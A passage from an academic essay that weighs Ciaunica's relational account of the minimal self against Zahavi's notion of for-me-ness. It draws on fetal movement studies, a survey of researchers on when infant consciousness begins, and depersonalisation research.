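But responses to touch also show less than imitation would have. Copying a face would mean that a newborn was responding to another person as someone like itself, whereas rooting towards a finger may only mean that it can tell its own body from something else, and it might respond the same way to a rubber finger. Who is touching them seems to matter to somewhat older babies. *Development of interoception* reports that their hearts slow more when their mother strokes them than when a stranger does.

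### From anticipation to awareness

Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica argue from fetal movements to self-awareness in roughly three steps. First, a fetus adjusts its movement before contact, so it anticipates what the contact will feel like. Second, anticipating a sensation means having an "anticipatory awareness" of it. Third, because the sensation will result from the fetus's own action, the fetus is aware of itself as an agent.

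Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica also cite recordings of the magnetic fields around the fetal brain, which show that by 35 weeks it responds when a series of tones breaks its pattern. They add that fetuses keep touching the edge of the part of the forehead that has nerves, and follow this edge as it moves during development. They describe this touching as testing the boundaries of "self" and "other".

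The second step is the weak one, because a system can predict the results of its own movements without experiencing anything. Yamada and colleagues built a computer model of a fetus with a cortex, a spinal circuit, muscles and skin receptors, and put it in a simulated womb. The model learned a map of its body by moving. Reissland and Austen, in *Goal directed behaviours*, explain that the tight space helped because pressure from the womb linked sensations in different parts of the body. Georgie and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that learned to predict what it would see when it moved its arm. Neither result is a reason to think the system felt anything.

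The forehead example has a similar weakness. A fetus with no sense of self or other would also keep returning to the edge if it repeated whatever movements gave it a changing sensation.

Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica's better argument is that the brainstem, which integrates signals from the body and matures before the cortex, is critical to the earliest human self-consciousness. A computer model has nothing like a brainstem. But if the brainstem explains early self-consciousness, anticipation adds little to the explanation. If a working brainstem is enough for experience, a fetus may be conscious whether or not it plans its movements, and if something more is needed, it isn't obvious that planning provides it.

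The paper is also more cautious in some places than in others. It acknowledges "important limitations" in treating behaviour as evidence of self-awareness, and says only that "one may speculate" about a link between coordinated movement and early conscious awareness. Yet it also says that the twin studies "demonstrate" anticipatory awareness, and that an early sense of self "appears present" in the womb. The evidence supports the paper's claim that the "fundamental ingredients" of bodily self-awareness are in place before birth, but does not yet show that a sense of self is present by then.

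### When consciousness begins

Ciaunica also disagrees with Tim Bayne and colleagues, who reviewed research on infant consciousness in 2023, about whether a fetus needs a working cortex to be conscious. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) quotes Bayne and colleagues as saying that proposed dates for the start of consciousness range from 24–26 weeks of gestation to around the first birthday. The earlier date is when connections first form between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex.

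Ciaunica responded in *The forgotten body* by adapting the distinction between the "easy" and "hard" problems of consciousness. In this version, the easy problem is when consciousness begins, and the hard problem is how conscious experience arises at all. Ciaunica objects that Bayne and colleagues address only the easy problem and take for granted that the cortex is what matters.

The two problems are difficult to separate because the date of 24 weeks makes sense only if consciousness depends on the cortex. On that view, the movements of a fetus at 22 weeks, or of a twin at 14 weeks, show that a fetus can plan without being conscious, but if consciousness doesn't depend on the cortex, they could be early signs of experience. Both sides can accept all the ultrasound results, so more studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter.

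Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers surveyed 247 researchers and others at two conferences in 2025, one on infant consciousness and one on the science of consciousness generally. 75% said that newborns are typically conscious, and 9% said that they are not. The most common answer for when consciousness begins was late pregnancy, from about 24 weeks, which 44% chose, while 13% chose an earlier date. But about half thought self-consciousness begins after six months of age, and only about 10% thought it begins before birth.

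These figures measure opinion and are not evidence of what newborns experience. Most people at the two conferences did not respond, and a fifth of those who did had never written about infants or consciousness. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also left "self-consciousness" undefined, so someone thinking of mirror self-recognition could choose a late date and still agree with Zahavi. On Zahavi's view, every conscious newborn already has pre-reflective self-awareness, so the 75% who think newborns are conscious should have dated self-consciousness to birth or earlier. Only 13% of respondents did. Most of the others either had a richer kind of self-consciousness in mind or think Zahavi is wrong, and their answers do not show which.

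## Whether the minimal self is shared from the start, and what depersonalisation shows

A fetus could be conscious from its first touches without its self being partly made of the person carrying it. Zahavi can agree that every human being develops inside someone else and still hold that each pain or taste belongs to only one subject.

### Parts and causes

*The touched self* treats other bodies as part of what makes up the minimal self, as flour is part of what makes up bread. The obvious objection is that they are more like the oven, which helps produce the loaf but isn't needed once the loaf is baked. When a caregiver leaves the room, a hungry baby still feels hungry, and still feels this hunger as no one else can.

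The dependence isn't constitutive of the self just because it is universal, since every human being has also developed in Earth's gravity and nobody concludes that gravity is part of the self.

A defender of Ciaunica could reply that a thing's history can be part of what it is. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and perhaps a self is a minimal self only if it grew out of contact with another body. But a burn from a sunlamp can feel exactly like a sunburn. If the minimal self depended on other people only in this way, a being with a different history could have exactly the same experiences without having a minimal self, so the claim would no longer be about what experience is like.

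### How Zahavi answers social accounts of the self

Zahavi has mostly answered arguments like Ciaunica's when other people made them. He comes closest to answering her directly in a reply in the same volume as *The touched self*, but Higgins (2018), in *The ‘We’ in ‘Me’*, describes that reply as a response to the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe. In *Self-defense*, Gallagher answers Bermúdez on ownership, which is a different dispute.

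In the reply to Ratcliffe, Zahavi distinguishes what people experience from how they experience it. Other people affect much of what we experience. A baby in its mother's arms feels warmth and pressure that it would not feel alone, but it still feels them first-hand, as it would feel anything else. Zahavi concludes that for-me-ness is the "thinnest" kind of self, and that relationships can build richer kinds only because it is already there.

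In *Self and other*, Zahavi also argues against the idea that self and other emerge from a shared life that at first belongs to nobody. A relation between subjects needs at least two subjects, so a life that belonged to nobody would contain no such relations. Kyselo (2016), in *The minimal self needs a social update*, quotes Zahavi's verdict that this idea "dissolves" the problem of how subjects relate rather than solving it.

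This is a good argument against fusion, but Ciaunica does not start from fusion, since she takes touch to separate two bodies as well as connect them. The argument still raises a dilemma for her. If the fetus is already a subject when it touches the womb, it already has for-me-ness, so the touch cannot be what creates it. If it is not yet a subject, the touch is not yet a relation between subjects. Ciaunica could answer that the subject and the relation begin together, just as a second child is a sibling from its first moment and could not be one alone. But being a sibling is by definition a relation to someone else, and feeling cold is not, so she would need a further reason to think that for-me-ness works the same way.

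Hans Bernhard Schmid defends a more radical view, that several people can share a single experience. His main example, from the philosopher Max Scheler, is two parents standing beside their dead child. On Schmid's reading, both parents feel one and the same grief. Zahavi (2018), in *Collective intentionality and plural pre-reflective self-awareness*, points out that Scheler goes on to say that the father and the mother each have their own process of feeling. Schmid also says that a composer, an oboist and a listener can share one joy after a symphony, although the composer is exuberant and the oboist merely contented. Zahavi asks how this can be a single feeling if it differs from person to person.

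Ciaunica's own example of holding hands supports Zahavi on this point. One partner feels a warm hand and the other feels a cold one, so they share the contact but not the experience.

### Higgins, Kyselo and Bower on the relational side

Higgins accepts that all consciousness has for-me-ness but denies that for-me-ness comes first in human development. Higgins argues that for-me-ness in its thinnest form is only a condition that every conscious being must meet. In a human life, it belongs to a living body, and other people influence from the beginning what that body feels. Higgins concludes that individual and relational selfhood are equally basic and that neither develops before the other.

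Higgins uses the philosopher Joel Krueger's description of breastfeeding to show how deep this influence goes. When a baby stops sucking, the mother jiggles it until it starts again. Newborns have little control over their attention, so the mother directs it for them. Adults also use attention to manage their emotions, as when an angry person calms down by thinking about something pleasant. Newborns cannot do this either, and rely on the caregiver to do it. Higgins concludes that mother and baby share experiences in the strong sense that a single experience belongs to both.

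That conclusion goes too far, because one person can control what another experiences without sharing the experience. A driving instructor with a second set of controls, for example, can decide where a learner goes, and so what the learner sees, but they each have their own visual experience. During a feed, only the baby tastes the milk. Higgins replies that mother and baby form a system that neither controls alone, but so do two people playing a duet, and each still hears the music from their own position. Higgins also relies on the claim that newborns copy facial expressions, which is now too doubtful to support much.

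Higgins's main claim is modest enough to survive without shared experiences. Higgins denies that the two kinds of selfhood are interdependent and claims only that they arise together in normal human development. Zahavi could accept most of this, though not the point about which comes first. But Ciaunica and Fotopoulou make the much stronger claim that other bodies co-constitute the self "by necessity", and they cannot use Higgins's argument to establish it.

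Kyselo objects that Zahavi describes an adult, and perhaps a Western one. Zahavi's subjects own their experiences completely and meet other people as clearly separate from themselves. Kyselo thinks that people achieve this separateness as they develop, and that it is exceptional even then.

Kyselo also criticises Zahavi's thought experiment about Mick and Mack, identical twins who are looking at the same white wall. An observer could find no difference between their experiences. Zahavi says the difference becomes obvious when the reader imagines being Mick, because only Mick's experience is there for Mick. Kyselo replies that the reader already knows there are two twins because they have two bodies, and that Zahavi is contrasting them from the outside.

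This is right about the reader, but Mick doesn't need to know that Mack exists to see the wall. Kyselo's objection therefore depends on what for-me-ness includes. Babies may well have to acquire it if it includes a sense of being different from other people, but they have nothing to acquire if it means only that an experience is present to whoever has it.

In *Sociality and the minimal self*, Bower argues that the unity of the self is hard to understand if the minimal self is asocial. Zahavi holds that experiences are unified by their own nature, without help from anything outside them. Bower also thinks Zahavi's idea of what would make a self social is too narrow. This seems a fair criticism of the debate with Schmid, because Ciaunica's fetus has only a body that another body keeps alive, with no "we" in mind and no shared grief or joy.

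### Whether both sides mean the same self

Zahavi separates two senses of for-me-ness in *Self and other* and returns to them in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*. He uses the minimal sense to define the minimal self. The more robust sense adds a feeling of familiarity, which William James called "warmth and intimacy". Zahavi thinks robust for-me-ness can be disturbed and perhaps disappear, while minimal for-me-ness remains as long as there is any experience.

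Much of what Ciaunica says about the minimal self fits the robust sense better. A caregiver's warmth could plausibly help to form a background feeling of being alive, at home in one's body and in touch with the world. If this is what Ciaunica means, both sides can be right. But a real disagreement remains, because Ciaunica also accepts Zahavi's claim that every experience comes with an implicit awareness of it as mine, and says that this awareness is rooted in the body. To show that other people are part of this awareness, Ciaunica would have to show that an experience could not be present to anyone without them.

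The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Jesús Ilundáin-Agurruza doubt that basic experience involves a self. If they are right, neither side has found a self in the newborn, and Ciaunica's evidence concerns only how experience and bodily control develop. Zahavi thinks much of this dispute is about words. He keeps the word "self" because he finds it more misleading to call experiences "anonymous" or "unowned".

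One part of that dispute is substantive. In *I Me Mine*, Guillot (2017) argues that awareness of an experience (for-me-ness), awareness of oneself (me-ness) and awareness that the experience is one's own (mineness) are distinct. They normally occur together, according to Guillot, but in depersonalisation a person may have for-me-ness without the other two.

### What depersonalisation is like

About 1–2% of people have depersonalisation as a lasting disorder, usually starting before the age of 25. Brief episodes are much more common. *When the Window Cracks* (Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer, 2020) cites survey estimates that 26% to 74% of people have one at some point in their lives. People with the disorder may feel that their body is not theirs, that their emotions are numb, that their memories happened to someone else or that the world is unreal. Unlike people with psychosis, they know these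 are only feelings.

Jane Charlton, who co-wrote the paper, has had the condition since smoking cannabis in March 2002. Charlton describes seeming to look out from the back of the head, and "a divorce or fracture between the world and me". Charlton felt that the body was still in the world while the mind only watched. For hours Charlton sought physical contact with other people to check that "I still existed".

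Ciaunica and colleagues compare the bodily self to a window that is normally so clear that people don't notice it. In depersonalisation the window is cracked, so people begin to notice what was there all along, and they see less clearly through it. They also can no longer move easily between living through their body and observing it. The more they check whether they feel real, the more they treat themselves as an object and the more detached they feel. On this view, depersonalisation changes the bodily self but does not remove it.

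The glass metaphor explains the constant self-observation well but the numbness less well. A crack makes glass more visible, but people with depersonalisation often complain of feeling too little. Ciaunica and colleagues also describe a predictive processing account in which the brain suppresses signals from inside the body, which would make the bodily self fainter. The two explanations are compatible if people notice the feeling because it has faded, as they notice a fan when it stops. But then they are noticing an absence, which is weaker evidence that the feeling is still there.

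The paper's evidence that touch survives when other feelings fade comes mainly from meditation. One very experienced meditator could lose all sense of a boundary between self and world, but still reported some bodily feeling and a faint sense of touching and being touched. This fits Ciaunica's view that touch is especially basic, but it is a single case, and the sense of touch may have persisted because a person sitting on a cushion is in constant contact with it.

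### How a defender of for-me-ness reads the same reports

The psychologist Pierre Janet applied a painful stimulus to the hand of a depersonalised patient. The patient said that it hurt and that the arm felt like withdrawing, but that it "was not a genuine pain". Ciaunica and colleagues take this to mean that the body was still protecting itself, but the patient had lost the sense that the pain was *mine*. Guillot quotes another patient, whose pain felt like somebody else's.

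Zahavi can accept these reports in full. The pain may have lost its warmth and familiarity, but the patient felt it and Janet did not, so for-me-ness in the minimal sense was still there. Higgins, who disagrees with Zahavi about much else, says the same about depersonalisation.

This reply is convincing, but it would work equally well against any report, because people can report an experience only if they have it. Depersonalisation can therefore neither refute nor support minimal for-me-ness, so Zahavi has to rely on the arguments about reflection and the infant in pain.

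The reports are more useful as evidence about the robust, felt self, since they show that it can fail while a person goes on thinking, talking and recognising their own body. It is harder to say whether it fails because something has gone wrong with bodily signals. Brain scans and measurements of bodily responses differ in people with the disorder, but Hunter and colleagues explain the disorder through anxiety. On their account, a brief feeling of detachment is a normal reaction to stress, and it becomes chronic when people take it for a catastrophe and grow more anxious, which brings on more detachment. The unusual bodily signals could then be a result of the disorder.

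We can learn little from either explanation about where the self comes from, because Charlton had a bodily self for years before it "fractured", and the cause of a disruption in adulthood may differ from whatever formed the self before birth.

### Touch, mirrors and the experiments so far

In 2021, Ciaunica and colleagues predicted that people with depersonalisation would feel more real and present when actively engaging with things and people through touch, but more estranged and more trapped inside their heads when looking at themselves in a mirror. They reasoned that touch connects a person to the world, while a mirror makes the person another object to inspect.

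Some people with the disorder already use touch in this way, handling objects to check where their limbs end or seeking contact with people close to them. But others compulsively touch their own faces in a mirror, which combines the supposed remedy with the supposed cause. Company doesn't help everyone either. *The Detached Self* (Farmer, Cataldo and colleagues, 2020) quotes a person with the disorder who said that "being with other people makes it worse".

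Ciaunica and colleagues have piloted a touch exercise in which people explored unfamiliar objects with their eyes closed and described the difference between touching and being touched. They left its use in depersonalisation for later research. Their published experiments mostly examine how people with frequent depersonalisation experiences process their own faces and bodies, so they provide only indirect evidence about the predictions.

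Farmer and colleagues, including Ciaunica, gave volunteers weak electrical pulses on both cheeks, one stronger than the other. People often miss the weaker pulse. Earlier experiments had found that they miss it less often when they watch fingers touch both cheeks of a face on a screen, especially if the face is their own. The team tested 63 people without selecting for a diagnosis and analysed the data from 40, 18 with frequent depersonalisation experiences and 22 with few.

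They expected people with frequent experiences to benefit less from seeing touch, but found the opposite. As they also expected, these people showed no special benefit from seeing their own face. Seeing fingers touch another person's face raised this group's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for an American football and only 3 for the participant's own face. The result suggests something unusual about how these people process their own faces. But the sample was small, and the comparison group did not benefit significantly from seeing touch, which makes it a poor baseline.

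Woźniak, McEllin, Hohwy and Ciaunica (2023) found a similar pattern with a different method. People usually respond faster and more accurately to their own face, and to an arbitrary shape if an experimenter tells them it stands for them. According to Woźniak's summary, *Depersonalization and self-representation*, people with more depersonalisation had a smaller advantage for their face but the usual advantage for the shape. Woźniak calls this a "double dissociation", but it is a single one, because a double dissociation would also require people who had lost the advantage for the shape and kept it for the face.

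Both results fit the prediction about mirrors a little, since they suggest that one's own face loses its privileged place in depersonalisation. In *Estranged from oneself, estranged from the others*, a summary of their project, Ciaunica and colleagues go further and say that self-related stimuli seem to impair processing. But neither experiment measured whether seeing their own face made people feel more estranged. Recognising a face on a screen also involves reflective self-awareness, so a problem with it need not affect the pre-reflective bodily self in Ciaunica's theory.

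An experiment at the University of Parma tested the felt body more directly, by measuring how far the space around the body extends in perception. People generally respond faster to a touch when a sound is close to them, so researchers can use response times to estimate where this space ends. They expected a weaker boundary in 35 people with frequent depersonalisation experiences than in 35 with few, but found no difference between the groups. The group with frequent experiences was worse, however, at placing events in time relative to an imagined present.

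The evidence on screens is also indirect. *Zoomed out* reports a survey from the COVID-19 lockdowns in which Ciaunica and colleagues found more depersonalisation among people who had increased their time on video calls, social media and online games. This fits the idea that people need physical contact to feel real, but people who already feel unreal may also spend more time online.

Two studies of touch are more encouraging. *Top-Down Influence Leads to a Reduced Sense of Body Ownership* reports that people with depersonalisation tendencies can feel that a body is theirs when what they see matches what they feel on their skin. The researchers suggest that it might help these people to watch themselves touch their own body, which would mean that sight is not always harmful. *Active self-touch restores bodily proprioceptive spatial awareness* used the rubber hand illusion, in which people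 see a fake hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand and misjudge where their hand is. In the first experiment, 16 people experienced the illusion and then touched themselves through a pair of linked robots for 15 seconds. Active self-touch restored their sense of where their hand was. But knowing where one's hand is is not the same as feeling present, and the study was not about depersonalisation.

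Researchers could test Ciaunica's prediction directly by randomly assigning people with the disorder to handle objects, have someone else move the objects across their hands, or look in a mirror, and asking them before and after how present they felt. If handling objects worked best, this would support the prediction and might lead to a treatment. It would not show that other people co-constitute the self, because handling an object such as a stone need not involve another person.
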